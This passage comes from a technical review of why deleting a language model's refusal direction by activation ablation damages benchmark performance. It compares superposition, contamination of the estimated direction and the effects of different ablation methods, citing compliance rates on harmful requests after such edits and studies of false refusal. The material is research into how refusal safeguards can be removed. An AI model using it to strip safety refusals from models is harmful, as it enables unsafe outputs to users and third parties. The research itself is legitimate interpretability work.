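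Qwen3 32B's score fell from 74.7% to 72.6% when its refusal direction was removed, a net loss of 21 questions out of 1,000, but was 74.8% when a random direction was removed instead. Whether chance could explain the drop depends on how many individual answers changed. If the edit had switched 50 answers between right and wrong at random, the net change would typically be about √50, or 7, and a drop of 21 would be very unlikely. With 130 switches, it would typically be about 11, and a drop of 21 would be less surprising. Both counts are plausible, since compressing models often switched 5% of answers in Dutta and colleagues' experiments and sometimes more than 13%. Qwen3 32B also had the largest change of six models, and the largest of six random changes tends to be bigger than a typical one.

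Removing an arbitrary direction caused no loss, so if the loss from removing the refusal direction is real, it comes from something about that direction in particular. This counts against general crowding as the cause. The refusal direction could still overlap with another particular direction, it could mix refusal with something else, or the affected ability could share some of refusal's computation.

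Deleting a random direction may be harmless partly because it removes so little of the activation, which is a weakness of this control. A random direction differs from the refusal direction in how much of the activation lies along it, as well as in what it represents. If an activation has length 100 and a component of 10 along the refusal direction, its component along a random direction is typically 100/64, or about 1.6. Deleting the random direction would then move the activation only about a sixth as far. By the overlap formula, the typical change in another feature's reading would be about 0.02 instead of 0.16.

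A stricter control would match the size of the change. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction that represents the language of a text, compares each steering vector it adds with random vectors of the same length, to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of disturbing the activations at all. An equivalent test for refusal would move each activation as far as ablation does, but in a random direction, and then measure MMLU. If scores did not fall, but deleting the refusal direction lowered them, the size of the disturbance could not explain the drop.

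### Why related features might overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. In incidental interference, unrelated features that rarely occur together share dimensions to save space. In structural interference, features share dimensions because the relationship between them matters, as it does for the days of the week.

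Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a network that stores five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Deleting the direction for scissors lowers the readings for rock and paper from 1 to 0.75, because each has an overlap of −0.5 with scissors and loses the square of that overlap, 0.25. The readings for heads and tails don't change. The damage in this example is confined to related features, although they write that under superposition, modifying one feature "inevitably perturbs others", and link this to the side effects of steering.

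Elhage and colleagues found a more complicated pattern of overlap in earlier toy models. Features that occurred together were perpendicular if there was room, pointed in similar directions if there wasn't, and merged into one when space was tighter still. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions when they had to share space. With 20 features in two correlated groups of ten and a space of ten dimensions, the features within each group were perpendicular and the two groups overlapped.

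In a language model, this kind of arrangement could place an arithmetic feature opposite the refusal direction, because hardly any prompts involve both. But many other features also rarely occur with refusal, so this gives no particular reason to expect damage to arithmetic. And if the refusal direction is inactive during arithmetic, deleting it would weaken the arithmetic feature by only the square of their overlap.

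Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that these toy models leave out an important property of real data, the complicated correlations among thousands of features. They trained small networks on samples of Wikipedia text. Each sample recorded only which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network compressed this record into a few hundred dimensions and then reconstructed it. Each word was one feature, so the researchers knew exactly what the features were.

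When the network had 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together, so their directions overlapped systematically. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. Overlap between correlated features is efficient because they can share weights. A text that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so the network can use the direction for "December" to help detect "Christmas". The interference is then useful, whereas in the standard account it is noise that the network has to filter out.

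A network's reconstruction of a word can depend heavily on related words. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present. In real text, the reconstruction captured more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames increased the output for "Beatles". The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". A ReLU with a negative constant suppressed false positives when related words appeared without "Beatles".

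Deleting a direction would do more harm in such a network than in one where interference is only noise. Without the direction for "December", a later layer would lose evidence it used to detect "Christmas". The damage would mostly affect features that often occur with the deleted one.

If language models store refusal in this way, deleting it should mainly affect features that accompany refusal in the training data, such as danger, illegality or caution. This prediction fits the consistent losses that Arditi and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, but it does not obviously explain Qwen 7B's loss in arithmetic.

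It's also uncertain how far the theory applies to language models. Prieto and colleagues studied networks that only reconstruct lists of words, and they did not delete behavioral directions. Even in those networks, when the researchers added dimensions, the directions for the months of the year became perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped. Correlation between two features therefore doesn't guarantee that their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the training objective and the full pattern of how features occur, not on correlation alone.

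### How to test whether superposition is responsible

Siu and colleagues, whose benchmark found side effects on social behavior and moral judgment, propose superposition as an explanation but call it a "candidate hypothesis" that their data do not establish. They consider it the simplest explanation that fits, and none of their measurements depend on it. They argue that the side effects vary with the model, the steering method and the target behavior, as one would expect if models arranged their features differently and each method found a slightly different direction.

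The damage varies between models and methods, but this is only weak evidence for superposition. Directions that mix several features would vary in this way, but so would the amount of computation that two abilities share.

Siu and colleagues describe superposed features as sharing neurons, but finding shared neurons wouldn't settle the question either, because the effect of ablating one feature on another depends on the angle between their directions. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features are each stored in a single neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The features are still perpendicular, so deleting one direction leaves the other feature intact.

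To establish superposition as the cause, Siu and colleagues say, researchers would have to isolate the overlapping features behind each side effect and show that the steering direction has a component on them. They think this is beyond what measurements of activations can currently support. The overlap formula suggests what such an experiment could look like for Qwen 7B's loss in arithmetic:

- Find directions that the model uses for arithmetic, using data that contain no refusals, and confirm by intervening on them that arithmetic depends on them.
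- Measure how much each one overlaps with the refusal direction, and how large the component along the refusal direction is on arithmetic problems.
- Use these two numbers to predict how deletion changes each reading, and check whether the changes are larger in Qwen 7B than in models that lost nothing.
- Undo only those changes in the edited model and see whether its arithmetic recovers.

Recovery would be strong evidence that the overlap caused the loss, provided that equally large corrections along other directions did not help. Finding the arithmetic directions would probably be the hardest part. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidates, but researchers would still have to show that the model uses them.

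Even a successful result would not show that the overlap exists because the model has too few dimensions. Testing that requires varying the crowding and checking whether the damage changes too. Shi and colleagues describe a similar test for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model err. Some researchers also attribute these attacks to superposition. In small classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes, attacks exploited the overlap between class directions. When the researchers gave the classifiers as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

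Training language models of different widths just for this purpose would be expensive, and wider models would differ in other ways too. Researchers could instead reduce the overlap between features in a model of fixed size. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) does this by making features in language models almost perpendicular, and studies whether intervening on one feature then leaves others unaffected. To apply this approach to refusal, researchers would compare the damage from ablating the refusal direction in two versions of a model that were equally capable beforehand and differed mainly in how much their features overlapped.

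Any such test must also account for r̂ being an estimate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from two sets of prompts can pick up other features that happen to differ between the sets. Suppose the true refusal direction is perpendicular to w, but the estimate is 0.98 times the true direction plus 0.2 times w. The measured overlap between r̂ and w is then 0.2, large enough to cause damage, even though the model stores the two features without overlap.

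## Does the extracted direction contain more than refusal?

The extracted direction usually contains more than refusal. It is estimated from harmful and harmless prompts that differ in more than whether the model refuses them, so deleting it also deletes part of those other differences. Experiments with more carefully chosen directions suggest that this explains a good part, but not all, of the loss on TruthfulQA.

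### How other differences enter the estimate

Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. The difference in means is then

r = Σᵢ (mᵢ − nᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, mᵢ is its average strength on the harmful prompts, and nᵢ is its average strength on the harmless ones. A feature drops out only if its average strength is the same in both sets. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, r includes grammar. The same goes for topic, length and tone.

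A feature can also contribute to r because it appears only in the harmless prompts. If some harmless prompts are math problems and no harmful ones are, mathematical features have negative coefficients and r points slightly away from them. Ablation removes a component whatever its sign, so it weakens those features too. Ablating r could therefore damage arithmetic even if the model represented refusal and arithmetic entirely separately.

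*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes averaging over many prompt pairs as a way to minimize such confounding. But averaging does not remove systematic differences, and adding more prompts of the same kind only makes the estimate of them more precise.

### What an impure direction deletes

The simplest case has one unwanted feature:

r = refusal signal + unwanted component

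Suppose many of the harmful prompts are about drugs or explosives, so a chemistry feature is stronger on that set. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, with u the true refusal direction and v the chemistry direction. If the sets differ by 12 in average refusal strength and by 5 in average chemistry strength, then r = 12u + 5v. This has length 13, so r̂ is about 0.92u + 0.38v. The table shows what deleting r̂ does to three prompts.

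| Prompt | Refusal before | Chemistry before | Refusal after | Chemistry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry homework | 0 | 10 | −3.55 | 8.52 |
| Harmful request, no chemistry | 12 | 0 | 1.78 | −4.26 |
| Harmful request about chemistry | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The homework question loses 15% of its chemistry feature, which is (5/13)². Its refusal component also goes from 0 to −3.55, which could cause additional errors if later layers rarely receive negative values for that component.

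Removing r̂ completely erases both features from the harmful request about chemistry, so the damage depends on what else is active in the prompt. In the harmful request without chemistry, some of the refusal feature remains because r̂ doesn't point exactly along u. An impure direction can therefore remove less of the refusal feature than a pure one while also doing more damage.

In practice, an estimated refusal direction r̂ probably contains many unwanted features. If r̂ has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true refusal direction, about 15% of its squared length lies elsewhere. Removing r̂ would hardly affect any of the unwanted features if that 15% were spread over hundreds of them. The removal would matter more if most of the 15% lay along one feature that an ability depends on.

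### How much contamination is there?

The clearest demonstration that contamination does harm comes from work on concepts other than refusal. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered a model toward ten concepts. They used the AxBench benchmark to score the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They estimated each concept's direction twice, from two equally large sets of examples. One set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group of topics.

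The skewed set lowered the score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The estimated direction had an overlap of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Removing only that component raised the score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that it caused the loss. But the skew was extreme, and the researchers added directions rather than deleting them. The score also measures how well steering worked, not whether the model lost unrelated abilities.

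A direction extracted by contrasting examples can also encode a preference for one answer. Suppose a model's mistakes on a two-choice task fall mostly on one choice. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that a vector meant to separate the model's successes from its failures will then also separate the two choices. Steering with that vector may simply push the model toward one answer.

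The most obvious extra component of a refusal direction is harmfulness, because contrasting harmful with harmless requests varies both harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, but by whether the model refused at the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request.

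The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, but it generally left the answer to this question at "No", so the two directions have different effects.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have an overlap of only about 0.1. At that overlap, deleting the refusal direction removes just 1% of the harmfulness component when that component is present alone. The refusal direction in that model therefore probably contains little harmfulness, at least if it is extracted at the end of the prompt. A direction estimated at an earlier token could contain much more.

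The direction also affects how a model words its refusals. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) used questions that Gemma 2 9B already declined to answer about itself, such as the contents of its system prompt. They added the harmful-minus-neutral direction and counted expressions like "dangerous" and "illegal". The count rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave counts of 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused over 80% of the time, but its refusals now referred to harm instead of to being a language model.

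That experiment used only ten questions, but the count was above the original average in all ten, and a smaller Gemma 2 model showed a similar effect. Whether wording counts as contamination depends on how refusal is defined. If the same direction also supports warnings in ordinary answers, deleting it could make a model sound less cautious. This might be related to Fafuła's finding that edited models used fewer words of doubt, although words of doubt are different from words about danger.

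Contamination can also make two features look more closely related than they are. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) compares the refusal direction with one that separates answerable math and code questions from impossible ones, such as asking for the value of an undefined expression. The average overlap across 11 models was 0.24, far more than expected by chance.

About 81% of the overlap came from the directions along which ordinary, answerable prompts vary most, which reflect features such as topic, format and sentence structure. When Du and Hu removed those directions, the average overlap fell to about 0.10. Much of the apparent relationship between refusal and impossible questions therefore came from features that have little to do with either. The overlap ranged from 0.06 to 0.78, so contamination may be much worse for some combinations of model and prompts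 than for others.

### A direction trained to limit side effects

If contamination causes the damage, deleting a better-chosen direction should cause less of it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by learning a direction through optimization instead of taking a difference in means. They optimized for a direction that suppressed refusal when deleted and caused it when added, with a penalty if deleting it changed the model's answers to harmless prompts. Taking a difference in means involves no such penalty, although researchers can discard bad candidates afterwards.

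In a comparison of the two kinds of direction across seven chat models, the learned direction reduced the TruthfulQA loss by an average of 40%. The table gives the scores for three of the models, including those with the largest and smallest reductions.

| Model | Before | Difference in means deleted | Learned direction deleted | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
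| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |

The two directions suppressed refusal about equally well on a standard set of harmful requests, with scores within 2.3 points of each other in every model. A weak effect on refusal therefore doesn't explain why one direction did less damage.

Results on the other tests are less clear, partly because there was little damage to reduce and the differences are small enough that they could be noise. Averaged over the seven models, MMLU fell by 0.7 points with the difference in means and 0.3 with the learned direction. GSM8K fell by 0.7 points with the difference in means and rose by 0.1 with the learned direction, while ARC fell by 0.3 with either. The learned direction did not do less damage in every model. Llama 3 8B lost 2.6 points on MMLU with the difference in means and none with the learned direction,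 but Gemma 2 2B lost 0.2 points with the difference in means and 1.2 with the learned direction.

The layer and token position at which researchers estimate a difference in means also matter. Wollschläger and colleagues examined candidate directions from many layers and positions in Qwen 2.5 7B. Only one could both induce refusal and stay within Arditi and colleagues' limit on side effects.

The comparison doesn't show exactly why the learned direction did less damage. The optimization began from a random direction, so its result isn't just the difference in means with unrelated components removed. Since several directions can control refusal in one model, the optimization may have found a different one that matters less for TruthfulQA performance. The penalty also discourages any change to harmless answers, whatever the cause. It might therefore favor a direction along which harmless prompts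 have only a small component, since removing that direction would change their activations less.

### Separating false refusal from proper refusal

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove these false refusals without affecting proper ones. They estimated a false-refusal vector as the difference in means between wrongly refused requests and ordinary harmless ones.

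That vector also contained much of proper refusal, so Wang and colleagues removed its component along the proper refusal direction. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B complied with requests after they deleted each vector.

| Vector deleted | Harmful requests | Wrongly refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Proper refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal, before separation | 46.1% | 100% |
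| False refusal, after separation | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Before the separation, deleting the false-refusal vector made the model comply with nearly half of the harmful requests. After the separation, deleting the vector left the compliance rate almost the same as in the unedited model. However, the more precise vector was less effective at removing false refusals, and about 40% of them remained.

This is more direct evidence of contamination than the learned direction provides, because removing a specific unwanted component nearly eliminated a specific side effect. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers chose the most effective vector again after the separation, and the new vector could come from a different layer or token position.

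In tests of the separated vectors on five models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, compliance with wrongly refused requests rose by 13 to 51 points. On the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test, compliance went from 2–5% to 4–6%. General abilities hardly changed. All ten MMLU and ARC scores fell, but only by 0.4 points on average and at most 1.1, and perplexity rose by at most 0.2.

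Those abilities would probably have survived without the separation. Wang and colleagues had already discarded candidate vectors that greatly changed the model's first-token predictions. When they separated the vectors only partly, compliance with harmful requests went up but MMLU scores stayed about the same. Removing Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions, which had not been separated this way, also did little damage to scores on these tests.

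False refusal may not have a single direction of its own. On OKTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compliance changed by only −1 to +6 points in Wang and colleagues' five models. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied cases where Llama 3.1 8B refused ordinary tasks, such as translation, because the text contained alarming phrases. The false-refusal directions differed from task to task, and their average had an overlap of 0.41 with the general refusal direction in one middle layer. Deleting the general direction reduced proper refusals more than false ones. A vector estimated from one kind of false refusal may therefore miss others.

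### How much of the damage is estimation error?

Averaged over Wollschläger and colleagues' seven models, deleting the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the learned direction lowered them by 3.1. Deleting the learned direction suppressed refusal just as well, so the extra 2.5-point loss was avoidable, and at least part of the damage came from the choice of direction.

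It's harder to say how much of the 2.5 points came from unwanted features in the average. Two preprints disagree about how much harm such features do. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, attributes most of the shift in a model's predictions after ablation to components unrelated to refusal. That conclusion is based on perplexity and first-token KL divergence, not on tests of ability. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that matching the topics of harmful and harmless prompts yielded no working direction in one small model, and argues that the topic component does no damage.

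Topic matching doesn't always fail. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent refusal directions from matched prompts in six models. Petrov could still be right that some contamination is harmless. Removing an unwanted component does damage only if the model uses that feature for the task, so a direction could contain a lot of topic information without its removal affecting arithmetic.

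Researchers could test whether contamination explains a loss in arithmetic by adapting Xenos and colleagues' experiment. They would vary the amount of math in one of the two prompt sets and measure the loss on GSM8K each time. If contamination is responsible, the loss should shrink as the amounts of math in the two sets become equal. If the loss stays the same, it must have another cause.

The remaining 3.1-point drop on TruthfulQA might come from contamination that the optimization failed to remove. In Qwen 2.5 3B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced side effects further and barely weakened the direction's effect on refusal. Beyond a certain strength, however, the direction no longer suppressed refusal well. This would be expected if some of the damage came from removing refusal itself, or from setting the direction's component to zero, but it could also be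 a limit of the optimization.

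## Does the method of deletion cause damage of its own?

Deletion causes damage of its own in at least some models. Setting a component to zero can push activations to values the model almost never produces, and in two models described below this led to nonsense or endless repetition. Subtracting a fixed vector instead usually disturbs a model's predictions even more. Deletion also rescales the rest of the activation, and it usually removes the same direction at every layer. Both could do damage, but the experiments below don't measure either effect separately, and they don't link any of these problems to a loss in arithmetic.

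### Zero can be an abnormal value

Suppose a refusal direction is perfectly pure, and that ordinary prompts have an average component of 5 along it, with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all ordinary prompts then have components between 2 and 8. Zeroing moves the average one by five standard deviations, to a value that later layers have practically never received. Affine ablation returns it to 5:

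x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + 5r̂

Zeroing and affine ablation both give every prompt the same component along r̂, so both erase any information in its variation across prompts. If both are applied at the same place, their results differ only by the constant vector 5r̂, so any damage that only zeroing causes must come from the missing constant.

The constant matters because training may have set later layers' thresholds with it present, as with other interference. Zeroing removes the constant even on prompts unrelated to refusal.

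Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that plain ablation assumes, without justification, that zero means a behavior is absent. Typical activations are often far from zero, and most behaviors are typically present to some degree. They therefore introduced affine ablation, named for affine functions, which can include a constant term, unlike linear ones.

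Marshall and colleagues' most striking example is Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running state forward instead of using attention. After plain ablation, the model produced a string of digits and word fragments, but it wrote coherent text with the constant restored. They inspected the activations and concluded that plain ablation was too strong an edit in this model, unlike in Llama 2. However, they illustrated the difference with a single prompt, and they measured control over refusal, not performance on other tasks.

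### A closer test at the last layer

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, tested the idea on eight chat models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They edited the residual stream only after the last layer, where nothing remains except a normalization step and the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores. This let them work out exactly what ablation does:

new scores = k(old scores − √d · cos θ · f)

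Here d is the number of dimensions, θ is the angle between the activation and r̂, and f is a fixed list of numbers, one per token, that shows which tokens r̂ promotes. The positive factor k comes from normalization. Ablation therefore always subtracts the same pattern, f, and cos θ determines how much of it.

The edit leaves activations on ordinary prompts nearly unchanged only if cos θ is near zero on those prompts. But last-layer activations cluster around a shared direction, far from the origin, and if r̂ overlaps with that direction, every ordinary prompt has a sizable component along r̂. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average cosine was 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones, so zeroing moved harmless activations almost as far, relative to their length, as harmful ones.

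Dang and Ngo's correction, centered ablation, makes the direction perpendicular to the average harmless activation before deleting that direction. Harmless prompts then have an average component of about zero along it, so setting the component to zero gives it a normal value. In Gemma 2 9B, plain ablation turned half of the answers to harmful requests into repetitive text, compared with 1% under centered ablation.

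The formula helps explain the repetition. If the subtracted pattern varies more across the vocabulary than the model's own scores do, the same few tokens score highest at every step. Dang and Ngo calculated the ratio of the two spreads for 144 combinations of model, direction and sample of prompts. The ratio exceeded 1 in only six, all plain ablation of Gemma 2 9B, and those six were the ones that collapsed. Because only one model crossed the threshold, the threshold's exact value is uncertain.

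Collapsed text can also mislead automatic graders. One standard safety classifier labeled 1.7% of Gemma's repetitive answers as harmful, while another labeled 98.3% of the same answers that way. Depending on the classifier, a researcher could mistake a broken model for a safe one or for one that complies with everything.

On harmless prompts, the researchers counted how many answers had text less than half similar to the original. Centered ablation reduced this share from 44% to 26% in Llama 3.2 3B. In the four models whose refusal direction overlapped most with the shared direction, it preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more answers than plain ablation. In the other four, the difference was at most 5 points. This is good evidence that the abnormal value causes some of the disturbance, because correcting it helped most in the models with the most overlap.

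Affine ablation did worse than centered ablation in this experiment, although both methods account for the average harmless activation. In the three models with the largest overlaps, the share of harmless answers that changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with affine ablation. For Llama 3.2 3B, this implies that affine ablation changed at least 65% of harmless answers, compared with 44% for plain ablation. In Gemma 2 9B, a language model judge rated the original harmless answer better in 28% of cases and the affine-edited answer better in 4.5%.

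Dang and Ngo attribute the difference to variation in how far activations extend along the shared direction. Affine ablation still removes part of this variation, whereas centered ablation preserves it. The difference may also arise because they estimated the constant from the last token of each prompt but applied it to every token of the answer. If the component is usually 5 at the end of a prompt but 1 in the middle of an answer, setting it to 5 in the middle of the answer changes it more than setting it to 0 would.

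None of these edits noticeably reduced ability. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points, even though plain ablation rewrote 88% of Gemma 2 2B's harmless answers. Scores on a 100-question sample of GSM8K stayed within noise, and most rewritten answers were about as good as the originals. But these edits came after the last layer, so they could not disrupt the calculations that produced the activation. The results are therefore little evidence of what an abnormal value does when dozens of layers still have to process it.

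### Deletion rescales what remains

Most current models normalize the residual stream activation before each attention layer and MLP reads it, dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Deleting a component shortens the activation, so normalization makes the remaining components larger than they would have been without the deletion.

Suppose an activation has length 20 and a component of 12 along r̂. Deleting that component reduces the activation's length to √(20² − 12²) = 16. A perpendicular component of 4 used to be 4/20, or 0.20, of the total length and is now 4/16, or 0.25. Every other perpendicular component's share of the length also grows by 25%.

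Rescaling multiplies the other components by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the activation and r̂ (0.6 in the example). At a cosine of 0.3, which is close to the averages in Llama 3.2 3B's last layer, they grow by only 5%, and at 0.1 by 0.5%. Rescaling is therefore likely to matter only if the deleted component makes up a large part of the activation. Affine ablation avoids most of this rescaling on ordinary prompts whose components along r̂ are close to the average, because it hardly changes the length of their activations.

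After the last layer, this growth factor is the k in Dang and Ngo's formula. It multiplies all vocabulary scores equally, so it cannot change which token ranks first. But it does make the top-ranked token more likely to be chosen when the model samples at random. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73%. Multiplying both scores by 1.25 raises that to 78%.

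Rescaling could have more effect in earlier layers. An MLP applies thresholds to its inputs, so enlarging them can activate neurons that would otherwise stay off. Attention could also become more concentrated on a few tokens. Both effects are plausible given the architecture, but the experiments described here don't measure how much they contribute to lost ability.

Researchers could test whether rescaling causes the performance loss by deleting the component but still dividing by the activation's original length during normalization. If performance recovered, rescaling would be responsible. Stretching the edited activation back to its original length before normalization wouldn't work, because normalization would cancel the stretch.

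### One direction at every layer and token

Arditi and colleagues estimate a refusal direction, r̂, at one layer and one token position, then delete it at all layers and positions, both before and after each layer's attention. In a model with 80 layers, that is 160 deletions per token. Each deletion removes only what the model has written along r̂ since the previous one, so the total change isn't 160 times as large as the change from a single deletion. But every layer loses the ability to use r̂ for any purpose.

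This could do damage because r̂ may not have the same meaning at every token position and layer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations clustered by harmfulness at the end of a request but by refusal a few tokens later. Meaning can also change with depth. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions taken from the last layers because such directions can correspond to particular output words, such as the "I" that begins many refusals. But a direction taken from an earlier layer is still deleted in the last layers, where its removal might affect the scores of unrelated words.

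GPT-OSS-20B's architecture doesn't limit the deletion either. The model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the same direction from every expert's output, so the edit applied to every token regardless of which experts processed it.

Editing a single layer would leave r̂ available elsewhere, but later layers could write the refusal signal back into the residual stream. The best way to measure this trade-off would be to vary only the number of layers edited. The main comparisons of zeroing and affine ablation vary both the method and the number of layers, because they zero the component at every layer but apply affine ablation at just one.

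In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues compared the two methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, their measure of side effects. Effectiveness is the improvement in the target score as a share of the largest improvement possible. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement with an entanglement of 10% would have a ratio of 8. A negative ratio means the target score got worse.

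| Target | Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal | Zeroing | No direction passed the KL filter | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Removing refusal | Affine ablation | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Reducing bias | Zeroing | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Reducing bias | Affine ablation | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Reducing invented or contradicted facts | Zeroing | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
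| Reducing invented or contradicted facts | Affine ablation | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |

Affine ablation had the better ratio for refusal, as one would expect if zero were an abnormal value. But zeroing had the better ratio for bias in all three models. The refusal result could also come from editing fewer layers, or from choosing the best direction separately for each method. Siu and colleagues say their data can't separate the possible reasons the methods differ.

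An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers found that neither method was consistently better on tests of ability. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared zeroing at every layer with affine ablation at one layer, using several ways of choosing the direction. On GPQA's science questions, Llama 3.1 70B lost 2.0 to 2.5 points with zeroing and 4.2 to 5.1 with affine ablation. Llama 3 8B instead lost more with zeroing (2.0 to 2.7 points) than with affine ablation (at most 0.7). The researchers saw no significant differences between the methods overall, and note that a fair comparison is difficult when each method suppresses refusal to a different degree.

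An experiment could separate the effects by also testing zeroing at one layer and affine ablation at every layer, with the usual value measured separately for each layer. If the number of layers matters, both methods should do less damage at one layer than at every layer. If the abnormal value matters, affine ablation should do less damage than zeroing when both edit the same layers.

### Subtracting a vector is a different edit

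Researchers can also suppress refusal by subtracting the difference in means, r, from every activation. This shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation shifts each one by the size of its component along r. Suppose again that this component averages 5 for ordinary prompts and 12 for harmful ones.

| Edit | Average component on ordinary prompts | Average component on harmful prompts |
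|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 |
| Affine ablation | 5 | 5 |
| Subtracting the difference in means | −2 | 5 |

Subtraction moves harmful prompts to the usual value for ordinary prompts, but it also pushes ordinary prompts past zero, to seven standard deviations from their usual value. Arditi and colleagues offer this as the reason subtraction disturbed their models more than ablation did. On text that each unedited model had written, ablation raised the loss by an average of 0.02 across the 13 models, while subtraction raised it by 0.31.

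The two methods suppressed refusal about equally well. In Llama 3 8B, the typical probability the model gave to each token of its own earlier text fell from 82% to 81% with ablation, but to 64% with subtraction.

Subtraction also did worse than ablation on general web text in all 13 models. On a set of instructions with ready-made answers, it did worse in nine models and slightly better in four. The number of edited layers can't explain why ablation did less damage, because Arditi and colleagues subtracted r at only one layer but ablated it at all of them.

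This is a robust finding about text prediction, but it doesn't show how subtraction affects arithmetic or reasoning, or that ablation is always gentler. If ordinary prompts averaged 10 along r̂ and harmful ones 12, subtraction would move ordinary prompts by 2, the gap between the two averages, while ablation would move them to zero, a shift of 10 on average. Subtraction also preserves the differences between prompts along r̂, which later layers might depend on.

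### Filtering directions and sparing irrelevant inputs

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues tested two ways of limiting side effects, one of which was the KL filter. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled, but the edits were also more effective at removing refusal and reducing invented or contradicted facts.

The filter made little difference when the target was explicit bias. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and method, the most effective edit already passed the filter, so the search chose the same settings with or without it.

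Arditi and colleagues used the same filter, so their results should include few cases where zero is an extremely abnormal value. But the filter rejects any direction whose removal disturbs predictions on harmless prompts, whether because zero is abnormal, because the direction contains unrelated features, or for some other reason. The filter's success therefore doesn't show which of these causes the damage.

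The other approach, conditional steering, edits the model only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, but its entanglement stayed near the level of filtered steering. This suggests that much of the damage from unfiltered steering came from applying it to prompts that didn't need it.

Conditional steering did poorly on bias because the prompts in the bias tests resembled the ordinary prompts the researchers had used to calibrate it, so the edit often activated when it shouldn't have. When the researchers used conditional steering to try to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting a text it had just read, the model still became more willing to answer harmful requests, much more explicitly biased, and worse at moral judgments.

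## Are the damaged abilities really unrelated to refusal?

Some of the damaged abilities are probably related to refusal. TruthfulQA often requires a model to reject what a question assumes, which resembles declining a request, so part of the loss on that test may be a direct effect of losing refusal. Refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance also seem to share some mechanisms, but estimates of how much they share vary enormously. In the two experiments below that removed a safety-refusal direction and checked whether models still declined for other reasons, they mostly did. There is no good evidence that shared mechanisms explain losses in arithmetic or coding.

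### What TruthfulQA rewards

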